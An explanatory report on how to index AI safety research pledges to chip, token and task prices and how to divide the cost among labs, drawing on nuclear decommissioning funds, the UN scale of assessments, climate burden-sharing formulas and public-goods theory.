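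A sum that follows the rental price exactly always buys the same number of chip-hours, so it is effectively a pledge of a fixed quantity. Pledging the chip-hours directly would be simpler, but researchers couldn't use them to pay salaries, and a contributor could save money by delaying delivery until chips got cheaper. An index is worth the added complexity when the money has to pay for several things whose prices change at different rates.

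### How the US indexes nuclear decommissioning funds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners of nuclear power plants to show that they will have enough money to decommission their reactors, which may be decades away. Its *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets the minimum amount in January 1986 dollars. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the US, the minimum is $105 million for a large reactor, and $75 million plus $8,800 per megawatt of heat the reactor can produce for a smaller one.

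Owners must adjust the minimum every year by a factor of at least

0.65 L + 0.13 E + 0.22 B

L, E and B measure how much the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen since the base date. Government agencies, not the plant owners who have to pay, publish the data for all three. L and E come from regional data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and B comes from the NRC's report on burial charges.

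Suppose labour costs have risen to 2.5 times their 1986 level, energy costs to twice and burial costs to ten times. The adjustment factor is then about 4.1, which raises the $105 million minimum to $429 million. Burial had a weight of only 22 percent in 1986 but accounts for more than half of the new total. Adjusting for labour costs alone would give only $263 million, so even a small item needs its own entry if its price might move very differently from the rest.

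The formula sets a minimum, and an owner may use a higher estimate. Owners report on their funds at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. At about the five-year point, they must also submit a new cost estimate that covers the main factors affecting the cost. The index therefore only has to adjust the original estimate until a better one is available.

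The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has doubted that the formula is good enough even for that. In 2012 it compared the formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors. The formula gave only 57 to 76 percent of the detailed estimate for five of them, and 84 to 103 percent for the other seven. The NRC had meant the formula to cover the bulk of the cost but had never defined "bulk", so nobody could tell whether the formula was working. If the starting amount is too low, adjusting it with an accurate index won't correct the shortfall.

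A newer set of reactor rules is more flexible. Under eCFR's *§ 53.1030 Annual adjustments to cost estimates for decommissioning*, owners still adjust for labour, energy and waste burial every year, but they may use a site-specific adjustment factor if it has been part of an approved plan. AI labs could also use their own adjustment factors, since one lab's safety programme may spend mostly on chips and another's mostly on people. They should set the weight of each cost before anyone knows which prices will rise.

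### An index for safety research

The decommissioning formula has close counterparts for most of what an AI pledge would need.

| Part of the clause | Decommissioning rule | Safety research pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | Labour, energy and waste burial | Chip-hours, researchers' pay and energy |
| Weights | 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22 | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Source | Official statistics and the regulator's own report | A published index of chip rents and official statistics for pay and energy |
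| Base date | January 1986 | The start of year 0 |
| Lag | Adjustment once a year | Average over 12 months, ending three months before payment |
| If the index breaks | Nothing in the formula, but a new cost estimate before closure | A replacement series, joined to the old one in a month that both cover |

The running example has left out salaries until now. Suppose the labs' $200 million instead pays for a whole research programme, with $120 million for chip-hours, $60 million for pay and $20 million for energy. By year 3, chip-hours cost 50 percent less, pay has risen 20 percent and energy 30 percent. The index is

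I = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.79

The labs pay $158 million, and the researchers can buy exactly what they bought in year 0. Chip rent normally covers the chip's electricity, so the energy entry should include only power that the programme pays for separately.

Pay has risen from 30 to 46 percent of spending, and chip-hours have fallen from 60 to 38 percent. The clause should specify whether the next adjustment measures price changes from year 0 or resets the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and applies them to price changes since the last adjustment. Suppose the price of chip-hours halves again and nothing else changes. If price changes are measured from year 0, the index falls to 0.64 and the labs owe $128 million. If the weights are reset, the index falls to 0.55 and the labs owe $111 million, which is $17 million too little to buy the original basket.

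A general consumer price index would have been much less accurate. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached 1.09 after three years, and the labs would have owed $219 million for a programme that cost $158 million. In a compute shortage, it would have left the researchers with too little money. The 38 percent rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 would alone have made this basket 23 percent more expensive, far more than consumer prices ordinarily rise in five months.

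### Finding a price for a chip-hour

Chip-hours have the largest weight in the basket, and their price is the hardest to agree on. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month for its index of one-year H100 contracts, then checks the answers against actual transactions. It uses contract prices because most rentals last at least six months, at prices the two sides negotiate privately. Cloud companies' posted prices often stay flat for months and then jump, sometimes well after contract prices have moved.

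Shortages raised the price of renting AI chips in 2026. AI agents and image and video generators took up nearly all the spare capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry had expected H100s to get cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Memory for servers also cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and manufacturers raised server prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres as a result, which made the shortage worse.

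The rise continued after March but differed greatly between chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Andreessen Horowitz's figures for the increase since January: 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160 percent for the H200. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, but its data came from a separate company, Ornn Data.

Even for one chip, the price depends on the measure used. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index of $2.74 an hour with a median advertised price of $3.53. The programme's $120 million would rent 44 million H100-hours at the first price and 34 million at the second. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists H100s from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud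 companies.

The choice of chips can decide whether the index rises or falls. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted on-demand prices for three groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A pledge tied to the newest group would have grown by 157 percent, while one tied to the oldest would have shrunk by 40 percent. A pledge needs an index of the newest chips if it funds tests of a model that fits only on new hardware, but not if it funds alignment experiments that run well on H100s.

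The drafter should also avoid adjusting the pledge by the price a lab charges itself. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, describes a university that charged 1.2 yuan an hour for a chip that a commercial platform rented out at 1.92. SMM attributes the gap to subsidies and different costs, and warns against comparing the two prices. A lab that supplies compute from its own data centres has a similar internal price and can change it at will.

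SemiAnalysis is independent of any one lab, though it helps AI labs find chips and arranges some of the deals it uses to check its index. This involvement is probably acceptable for a pledge of this size if an auditor can inspect the method. The labs have some influence on rents, because they have kept H100s off the market by renewing old contracts. But under an index clause, higher rents increase what the labs owe, so they would gain nothing by pushing rents up.

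### Spikes and broken series

Short-term rents can change so fast that the payment depends on the day they are checked. The investor Tunguz reported that the B200's price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A pledge indexed to that price would have more than doubled in that time. With a 12-month average, it would have risen by only 13 percent, even if the whole jump had come at the start of the six weeks. However, researchers pay the higher price immediately, while the contributor's payments catch up later. The parties may also want to limit how much the payment can change in a year.

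A price index can also move because its data source changed, even when market prices did not. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked what AI companies charge for using their models and at first reported that quality-adjusted prices were falling by about 52 percent a year. But the last month of data came from current web pages, while all the earlier months came from archived ones. The 203 models with prices in both of the last two months showed a median change of zero. Zhu dropped the last month, and the estimated decline fell to about 40 percent a year. On a $200 million pledge, the difference between the two estimates would come to about $24 million in a single year.

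A compute price index will have to switch to new chips regularly, because old ones go out of use. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.00 an hour on the base date and $2.40 when the publisher stops tracking it, and the replacement chip rents for $4.80. Dividing $4.80 by $2.00 would give an index of 2.4, although neither chip's price changed that day. The usual remedy is to keep the index at its last H100 value, 1.2, in the month of the switch and then apply only later changes in the new chip's price. If that price falls to $3.60, the index falls by a quarter, to 0.9.

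Joining the series in this way misses one thing. If the new chip does 2.3 times as much work as an H100, an H100-equivalent hour costs only $2.09 on it, so the index should really have dropped to 1.04 at the switch. A pledge that counts H100-equivalent hours should use this second method. For the labs' research programme, the clause might read:

> Each January the labs will pay $200 million multiplied by 0.6C + 0.3W + 0.1E. C is the average one-year contract price of an H100-equivalent hour over the 12 months to September, divided by its average over the 12 months before year 0. W and E are the same ratios for researchers' pay and industrial electricity, taken from official statistics. If a publisher ends or changes a series, the auditor will choose a replacement and compare the old and new series in the same month, after converting chips to H100-equivalents. This clause adjusts only for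 prices, and the panel decides separately how much work the labs must fund.

### The price of an operation

An index of H100-equivalent hours tracks the price of the chips' basic operations. That price used to fall steadily. *The Price of Progress* uses a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, which means the price of an operation falls by about 23 percent a year.

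The decline seems to have stopped in 2026, at least for renters. A B200 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. An H100-equivalent hour on a B200 cost $1.00 in early March and $2.15 six weeks later. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour, or $4.14 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the $2.74 for an actual H100 in October. The figures come from different indices, so the comparison is rough.

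Buyers may well be paying for something other than operations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. This implies that the average H100-equivalent could do 77 percent more of this work at the end of the year than at the start. If the price of an operation had stayed the same, running a given set of agents would have become 43 percent cheaper, and a monitoring pledge tied to that price would have provided more money than needed. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, might be a better way to convert chips for that part of the basket. It measures performance, so a drafter would still need rents to turn it into a price.

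### The price of a token

Safety researchers who use a commercial model to write test questions or grade answers pay the developer for each token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, rather than renting chips. A token price might therefore seem a natural basis for an index.

The simplest method tracks each model's posted price from month to month. Using it, Zhu found that prices fell only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But companies rarely cut the price of an old model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that only compares each model with itself misses the improvement. The US consumer price index tracks software this way, so it would probably also miss most of the fall in price for a given level of quality.

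Zhu also built a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality in order to compare prices at the same quality. The index measures quality by combining scores on many benchmarks, and it shows prices falling about 40 percent a year. All of the decline came from better models entering the market, and half of it occurred in two months of 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The figures are based on list prices, so they exclude any discounts that large customers negotiate.

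Drafters have reason to be wary of the 40 percent figure, because it depends on how the data are handled. Zhu tried three ways of handling errors in the quality scores, with and without six benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data, and the estimated annual fall ranged from 29 to 59 percent. Dropping the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated distances between them, which the price index depends on. If these rates continued for three years, a $200 million pledge would fall to $72 million at the slowest rate and $14 million at the fastest. Zhu warns against forecasting from such a short period. Labs with that much money at stake would also have reason to dispute which benchmarks count.

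### The price of a completed task

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them to finish a task, so *The Price of Progress* multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. The five- to tenfold annual fall it found applies to the best-value models, and the factor is about half as large across all models. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone account for about a threefold fall each year.

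How fast the price falls depends heavily on the score to be reached. On one set of science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. After a year, a pledge of $80 million would shrink to $2.6 million if adjusted at the first rate and $47 million at the second.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, using the cheapest combination of model, settings and token budget at each level. Zhu could not confirm any fall in the price of a completed task. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models behind it and the number of tokens per task was measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu also covered the wider market, not just the lowest price at each level of performance.

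### Why testing gets more expensive while prices fall

The cost of a test is the price per token, times the tokens in each attempt, times the number of attempts. If the price per token halves but each attempt takes six times as many tokens, the test costs three times as much. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Larger models and longer reasoning outweighed the savings from cheaper tokens. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

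Better models also attempt longer tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that harder tasks often need more steps, and that training doesn't seem to remove many of them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, agrees that longer tasks explain the rise in cost but doesn't consider it an obstacle to automation. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a human on the longest tasks they can complete with 50 percent reliability. That helps a company replacing labour, but a tester still has to pay for every extra step.

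Spending also affects what a test finds. METR (2026) describes a model's ability as a curve of score against money spent, and argues that a good measure has to account for spending if scores keep rising with it. A dangerous-capability test run on a small budget might miss an ability that an attacker with more money could bring out. To draw the curve, testers have to run the same tasks at several budgets.

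In the running example, testing one model takes 5 units in year 3, up from 2, so its cost rises from $4 million to $5 million even if the price of a unit halves. With 28 models to test instead of 20, the total evaluation bill rises from $80 million to $140 million. The table shows what an $80 million pledge would become under different indices.

| What the pledge follows | Assumed change | Pledge in year 3 | Share of the $140 million covered |
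|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score | Falls fivefold a year | $0.6 million | 0.5 percent |
| Quality-adjusted price per token | Falls 40 percent a year | $17 million | 12 percent |
| Rent per chip-hour | Halves in three years | $40 million | 29 percent |
| Posted token prices of existing models | Fall 7 percent a year | $64 million | 46 percent |
| Consumer prices | Rise 3 percent a year | $87 million | 62 percent |
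| Cost of running frontier models | Triples every year | $2,160 million | 1,543 percent |
| Rent per chip-hour and assessed need | Rent halves, need grows 3.5-fold | $140 million | 100 percent |

These rates are unlikely to hold for three years, but they differ so much that the ranking would stay the same even if they changed considerably. Tying the pledge to the price of a given score would be worst for the researchers. That price falls because an old level of performance gets cheaper, which is little help to someone who has to test this year's model. Tying the pledge to the cost of running frontier models would make it too large, and the labs would probably abandon it.

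Indexing the pledge to consumer prices covers more of the need here than indexing it to chip rents, but only by luck. The $40 million under the chip index still buys the original 40 units, as an index clause should ensure. This falls short because the labs now need 140 units, and an unrelated rise in food and housing prices happens to make up part of the difference. If the number of tests had stayed the same, indexing to consumer prices would have given the researchers more than twice what they needed.

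The same applies to work that researchers do with AI tools. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. A safety team that adopts these tools could spend much more even as the price of each token falls. An index entry for AI services would account for the change in price, but the panel would have to decide how much of the extra use the pledge should fund.

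To do that, the panel needs to know what past work cost. *The Price of Progress* recommends that evaluators publish the price of running each benchmark. If they also published the chip-hours or tokens used, the panel could work out how much of any increase in cost came from higher prices and how much from longer tests.

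## Dividing the total among contributors

In year 3 the three labs need 300 units of compute, which cost $300 million now that the price of a unit has halved to $1 million. They still have to agree on how to split the cost, and each lab will favour the formula under which it pays least. A lab that refuses to pay can still use the research the others fund. A joint pledge therefore needs a formula the labs will accept and a rule for what happens if one leaves.

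### Four principles and their proxies

A drafter can divide the total by ability to pay, contribution to the risk, benefit received or equal effort. Nobody can measure any of these directly, so the formula has to use proxies.

| Principle | Proxy for an AI company | Proxy for a state | Who would gain from choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | Revenue, or compute above an exempt amount | National income, with a reduction for poor countries | Small labs and poor countries |
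| Contribution to the risk | Assessed risk, or the capability of its best model | Assessed risk from the labs it hosts | Labs with weaker or safer models, and countries without a leading lab |
| Benefit received | AI revenue it would lose after a serious accident | Population or national income | Labs that earn little from AI, and small countries |
| Equal effort | The same percentage of every lab's compute | The same percentage of every country's income | Labs whose models are risky for the company's size, and rich countries |

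Equal effort means every contributor gives the same percentage, as with a flat tax. Ability to pay usually means richer contributors give a larger percentage because they can spare it more easily.

Revenue can understate a lab's resources, since a lab with little revenue may have billions of dollars from investors. Compute is closer to what the labs contribute, but outsiders can estimate it only roughly. Capability scores usually have no meaningful zero, so their ratios don't give meaningful shares. If two models score 160 and 150, dividing the total in that ratio gives 52 and 48 percent, even if the first model is far more dangerous. Assessed risk is closest to what a safety pledge is for, and using it rewards a lab for becoming safer, but competent assessors can disagree widely about it.

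Each lab will favour the principle that benefits it. Nations do the same in climate negotiations, according to Zeckhauser's *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*. Suppose assessors attribute 70 percent of the three labs' combined risk to Lab A, 20 percent to Lab B and 10 percent to Lab C. Lab A has only half of the compute, so it would pay $150 million if the bill were divided by compute and $210 million if it were divided by risk. Labs B and C would each save $30 million by choosing risk. They could outvote Lab A, but if Lab A then rejected the pledge, the pledge would lose its largest contributor.

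### The UN scale of assessments

UN members divide the organisation's regular budget using a scale that they renew every three years, the same one that donors to the ozone fund use. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the shares for 2025 to 2027, "broadly according to capacity to pay". A technical body, the Committee on Contributions, prepares the scale in roughly these steps:

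1. It takes each country's gross national income, the total income of its residents, and averages it over three years and, separately, over six. It converts currencies at market exchange rates unless these would badly distort a country's income.
2. It deducts an allowance for foreign debt.
3. If a country's income per person is below the average for all members, it reduces the country's income by 80 percent of the shortfall. A country at half the average gets a 40 percent reduction. Countries above the average make up the difference.
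4. It raises any share below 0.001 percent to that floor.
5. It limits the least developed countries, a UN category of very poor states, to 0.01 percent each.
6. It limits every other country to 22 percent and spreads the excess over the remaining members.

The committee averages the results for the two periods to get the final scale. The US pays 22 percent, China 20.004 percent and Japan 6.93 percent. India pays less than Canada (1.106 percent compared with 2.543 percent) even though its economy is larger, mainly because of the low-income reduction. The US pays 22,000 times as much as Tuvalu, which pays the floor rate.

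Only the US is at the ceiling. If it would otherwise have owed 28 percent, the other members would have owed 72 percent between them. With the ceiling they owe 78 percent, which is about 8 percent more each on average. Germany's share would have been about 5.3 percent instead of 5.7.

A ceiling protects the organization's independence as well as its largest member. In the 1960s smaller countries often failed to pay their UN quotas, and Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) noted in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the resulting rise in the US contribution threatened the UN's independence. A safety fund that gets most of its money from one lab would have the same problem whenever the fund's researchers found something embarrassing about that lab's models.

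When a large country doesn't join, the ceiling can shift costs to small members. The US has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a conservation treaty that adapts the UN scale for its own budget. Without the US, every other share would rise by 28 percent. That would bring China's to 25.6 percent, but the treaty caps shares at 22 percent, so the other countries cover the excess and pay about a third more than they would on the UN scale. The contribution table of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) lists Afghanistan at 0.007 percent, for example, compared with 0.005 percent on the UN scale.

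AI labs could copy the fixed three-year term to avoid renegotiating every year, but averaging over several years suits countries better than labs. Suppose two labs start with equal compute, and over the next two years one triples its compute each year while the other doubles it. The faster lab ends up with 69 percent of their combined compute, but its share under a three-year average is 65 percent. The slower lab would therefore contribute 35 percent of the total while holding 31 percent of the compute.

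Unlike the labs, UN members have a treaty obligation to pay the share the Assembly assigns them. The Assembly adopted the resolution setting the current scale by 157 votes to 5. Some members still pay late, and the resolution urges them to settle their arrears.

### Combining two principles in one formula

The UN scale measures only ability to pay. Greenhouse Development Rights, a proposal for sharing the cost of dealing with climate change, adds each country's responsibility for the problem. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Right to development in a climate constrained world* combines the two in a Responsibility and Capacity Indicator:

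RCI = Rᵃ × Cᵇ, where a + b = 1

C is capacity, the sum of each resident's income above $9,000 a year, adjusted for local prices. R is responsibility, the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the same threshold. The proposal sets a at 0.4 and b at 0.6, on the grounds that overcharging a poor country with high emissions is less fair than overcharging a rich one with low emissions. A country's share of the bill is its RCI divided by the world total.

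The $9,000 threshold applies to each person's income, not the national average. Suppose two countries each have a million residents and an average income of $5,000. In the first, everyone earns $5,000, so the country has no capacity. In the second, 98 percent earn $3,000 and 2 percent earn $103,000. Its 20,000 rich residents each have $94,000 above the threshold, so the country's capacity is $1.88 billion.

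On 2005 figures, the US had 20.2 percent of world income, 31.8 percent of capacity and 37 percent of responsibility, so the RCI assigned it 34.3 percent of the bill. India had 6.1 percent of world income and was assigned 0.3 percent of the bill. If the total bill were 1 percent of world income, each country would pay 1 percent of its income under a flat tax. Under the RCI, the US would pay about 1.7 percent of its income and India about 0.06 percent.

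The numbers in the formula are judgments. The first edition put the threshold at 150 percent of a poverty-line income, while the Heinrich Böll Foundation's revised edition, *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, suggested 125 percent. SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* still uses this approach. It lets users choose the weights and the year from which emissions count, and SEI does not claim that any one result is correct. This flexibility is useful for comparing countries' pledges, but the parties to a contract have to fix the weights before they sign.

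Exempting some of each lab's compute would help small labs. Suppose the labs have 6,000 units of compute in total in year 3, in the same proportions as before, and each lab's first 1,000 units are exempt. Lab C's share of the non-exempt compute then falls from 20 percent to 7 percent, and Lab A's rises from 50 percent to 67 percent.

Because the RCI multiplies its factors, a contributor with zero responsibility pays nothing, however rich it is. The same method would let an AI lab with 20 percent of the compute reduce its bill to zero by persuading the assessors that its models posed no risk. Averaging its compute and risk shares would still charge it 10 percent of the total. Assessed risk is so uncertain that averaging is probably safer.

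### Dividing $300 million between three labs

Weighting compute and risk equally gives Lab A (50 + 70) / 2 = 60 percent, Lab B (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 percent and Lab C (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 percent. The first row of the table applies these shares to the $300 million, and the other rows show what happens if the labs cap Lab A's share at 50 percent or if Lab C withdraws.

| Case | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
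|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula alone | $180m | $75m | $45m | $300m |
| A pays at most 50 percent, B and C cover the excess | $150m | $94m | $56m | $300m |
| A pays at most 50 percent, nobody covers the excess | $150m | $75m | $45m | $270m |
| C leaves, nobody covers its share | $180m | $75m | – | $255m |
| C leaves, A and B cover its share | $212m | $88m | – | $300m |
| C leaves, and A still pays at most 50 percent | $150m | $150m | – | $300m |

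The ceiling shifts $30 million of the cost from Lab A to the other labs, which each pay 25 percent more than they would under the formula alone. Without the ceiling, Lab A gives 6 percent of its compute, Lab B 4.2 percent and Lab C 3.8 percent. With it, Lab A gives 5 percent and Lab B 5.2 percent, so Lab B gives the largest share of its compute even though Lab A creates more than three times as much risk.

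A ceiling on each member's share can become unreasonable when a member leaves. If Lab C leaves and the 50 percent limit stays, the two remaining labs must split the total equally, so Lab B has to pay $150 million, twice its original contribution. A drafter who wants a ceiling should make it lapse or rise when the number of members falls.

The pledge should also specify how to recalculate the shares when a lab leaves. If the remaining labs scale up their 60 and 25 percent shares proportionally, Lab A pays $211.8 million. If they recalculate from the compute and risk figures without Lab C, Lab A pays $210.4 million. The difference is small here but could be much larger if the departing lab had a lot of compute and little risk.

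When shares depend on risk, fixing the total also means that one lab's risk reduction raises the other labs' payments. If Lab A halves its risk, its share falls to 52 percent and it saves $24 million, which is a good incentive. But Labs B and C then pay an extra $24 million between them, although their own risk hasn't changed. The assessors can avoid this by reducing the total when the combined risk falls.

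### Why large contributors pay more than their share

Lab C may leave because it expects to benefit from the other labs' research without contributing, which is called free-riding. Much safety research is a public good, meaning that once it exists, others can use it at little or no extra cost or can't easily be kept from using it. If Lab A publishes a way to detect deceptive models, Lab C can adopt it without having contributed.

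Olson and Zeckhauser modeled an alliance in which each member decides for itself how much of a public good to buy. Each member keeps buying until another unit would cost more than that member thinks it is worth. The member that values the good most buys the most, and the others buy less because they already benefit from its purchases.

To apply this to the labs, suppose that one more unit of safety research, which costs $1 million, is worth the following amounts when G units already exist:

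- to Lab A, $2 million minus $5,000 × G
- to Lab B, $1.2 million minus $3,000 × G
- to Lab C, $0.8 million minus $2,000 × G

On its own, Lab A would buy 200 units, Lab B 67 and Lab C none. Once Lab A has bought 200, another unit is worth only $0.6 million to Lab B, so Lab B buys nothing and Lab A pays the whole bill. The labs get 200 units, although together they would gain from buying up to 300, the point at which one more unit is worth exactly $1 million to the three combined. This matches the two general predictions in Olson and Zeckhauser, that large members carry a disproportionate share of the cost and that the group buys too little.

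They tested the first prediction on 14 NATO members in 1964. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence, from 9 percent in the US to 1.7 percent in Luxembourg. The rank correlation was 0.49, which is moderate evidence from a small sample. The choice of measure also matters, because converting national income at market rates gives different comparisons from converting it by purchasing power (E-International Relations). Zeckhauser later pointed to the same pattern in OPEC, the group of oil exporters, in which Saudi Arabia took disproportionately deep production cuts to keep prices high. However, Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, argued that large nations were losing interest in funding international institutions as influence became more decentralised.

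Portugal was an exception in the NATO data. It had the second-smallest economy in the group but the second-highest rate of defence spending, at 7.7 percent. Its army was also fighting the independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser argue that members contribute more when the spending also serves their own purposes. Labs would likewise pay more readily to monitor their customers' traffic, which protects their own business, than for alignment research that rivals can read.

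Labs have an additional reason to free-ride because they compete with each other. A company may gain when a competitor falls behind, whereas an alliance usually loses when a member drops out. If Lab C gives chips to joint research, it can't use them to catch up with Lab A. The economist Charles Jones calls the race between labs a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026), he explains that each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should stay in the race.

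### Step-up clauses, minimum participation and matching

A step-up clause makes the remaining contributors cover the share of one that leaves. This protects the total but makes leaving more attractive. Without the clause, Lab C saves $45 million by leaving but loses 45 units of research, whereas with a full step-up it saves the money and loses no research. A limited step-up is a reasonable compromise. If no lab's contribution may rise by more than 10 percent, Labs A and B pay $280.5 million between them, so the research continues at 93.5 percent of the planned level and Lab C still loses some research by leaving.

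A minimum-participation clause delays the agreement until enough contributors have signed. In the example, a threshold of 80 percent of the shares would let Labs A and B start without Lab C. Any threshold above 85 percent would give all three labs a veto. The clause is meant to make each lab choose between joining and having no agreement, which is worse for the lab than letting the others contribute without it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing.

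The veto may still fail to bring in Labs B and C. They know that if the agreement collapses, Lab A will buy 200 units for its own use. Going from 200 to 300 units is worth $45 million to Lab B and $30 million to Lab C, but under the formula they would pay $75 million and $45 million, so they are better off refusing. If Lab A could convincingly threaten to buy nothing, both would sign, because Lab B would otherwise have to buy 67 units itself and Lab C would have only those 67 to use. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that large members can make such threats, since they would lose the most by carrying them out. The 60, 25 and 15 percent split therefore probably needs outside pressure, such as a law or large customers who refuse to deal with labs that don't contribute.

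Matching makes each contribution bring in others. Suppose that for every dollar Lab A adds, Lab B adds 60 cents and Lab C adds 40 cents. Lab A then gets two dollars' worth of research for each dollar it spends. All three labs now prefer 300 units, because each lab's share of the cost of an extra unit equals its share of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser identified this kind of cost-sharing as the way to remove both the shortfall and the unequal burden. If the labs instead split all costs 60, 25 and 15 percent, Lab A would prefer 280 units, Lab B 317 and Lab C 325, so Lab A would have a reason to argue for a lower assessment of need.

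Matching can also be limited to the additional work. If Lab A pays for the first 200 units, as it would anyway, and the labs share the next 100 in the ratio 50, 30 and 20, Lab A pays $250 million, Lab B $30 million and Lab C $20 million. All three gain compared with no agreement, but Lab A pays 83 percent of the total. In this example, no split both looks fair and would get every lab to join voluntarily.

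The amounts in the example are invented, and real labs may not know what safety research is worth to them. A drafter can reduce the problem without knowing, by sharing only the costs that benefit everyone. In year 3, evaluations and monitoring take 200 of the 300 units, and each lab could pay for its own. That leaves $100 million of alignment experiments to divide:

> Each lab will pay for testing its own models and monitoring its own traffic. Lab A will pay 60 percent of the cost of the alignment experiments that the panel approves, Lab B 25 percent and Lab C 15 percent. If a lab leaves, the others will cover its share in proportion to their own, but no lab's contribution will rise by more than 10 percent as a result. This agreement takes effect once labs with at least 80 percent of the shares have signed it.

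If Lab C now leaves, the gap is $15 million instead of $45 million, and the limited step-up fills $8.5 million of it.

### Joint funding in recent AI proposals

The best-known AI proposals set a percentage for each company. The AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research is an equal-effort rule, and the other commitments and proposals that Gan lists are also shares of a contributor's own resources. None of them includes a formula for dividing an agreed total among contributors, so a drafter has to borrow one from an arrangement such as the UN scale.

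Matching between countries has received more attention. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two rival powers that pause the development of stronger AI but continue safety research. Both gain from the pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret, so they have to pay for monitoring. Their compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative case, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. It can hold for 25.5 months if both countries also do matched safety research that the other can verify, because this makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

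That is a useful argument for matching clauses, since a contribution can help keep an agreement together as well as pay for research. But the extra 6.6 months depend on assumed national payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring would do more in the same model, extending the agreement to 31.8 months. Even this is only about half of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed for the US and China.

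### A tax on AI chips

A government can prevent free-riding among the companies it regulates by taxing them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a country should be willing to spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if the country gives no weight to future generations.

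For the US, 1 percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion, a thousand times the three labs' bill. The comparison is loose because Jones's figure covers any way of reducing the risk, not just safety research. Still, it suggests that labs' willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much research society needs. In the example, 300 units is the right amount only for the labs, because it leaves out everyone else who would suffer from a catastrophe.

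Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs to fund safety research, but this is not a worked-out plan. According to Gan, the paper raises the tax as a question on its last page, and the Stanford article notes that Jones does not fully describe the policies that could slow the race.

Suppose the labs buy $10 billion of chips in year 3. A 3 percent tax would raise the $300 million. If they buy chips in proportion to the compute they already have, Lab A pays $150 million, Lab B $90 million and Lab C $60 million, which is the equal-effort division. Lab C can't withdraw unless it stops buying chips or buys them where the tax doesn't apply. The tax is also easy to collect because a handful of companies make or buy most AI chips.

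The tax has drawbacks that a formula between labs avoids. It is not adjusted for risk, so a careful lab pays as much per chip as a reckless one. It also applies only to new purchases. If Lab C bought half of the new chips to catch up, it would pay $150 million while owning a much smaller share of all chips, and Lab A would pay nothing on its existing chips. Sellers would pass some of the cost on to universities and safety institutes, which would need a refund.

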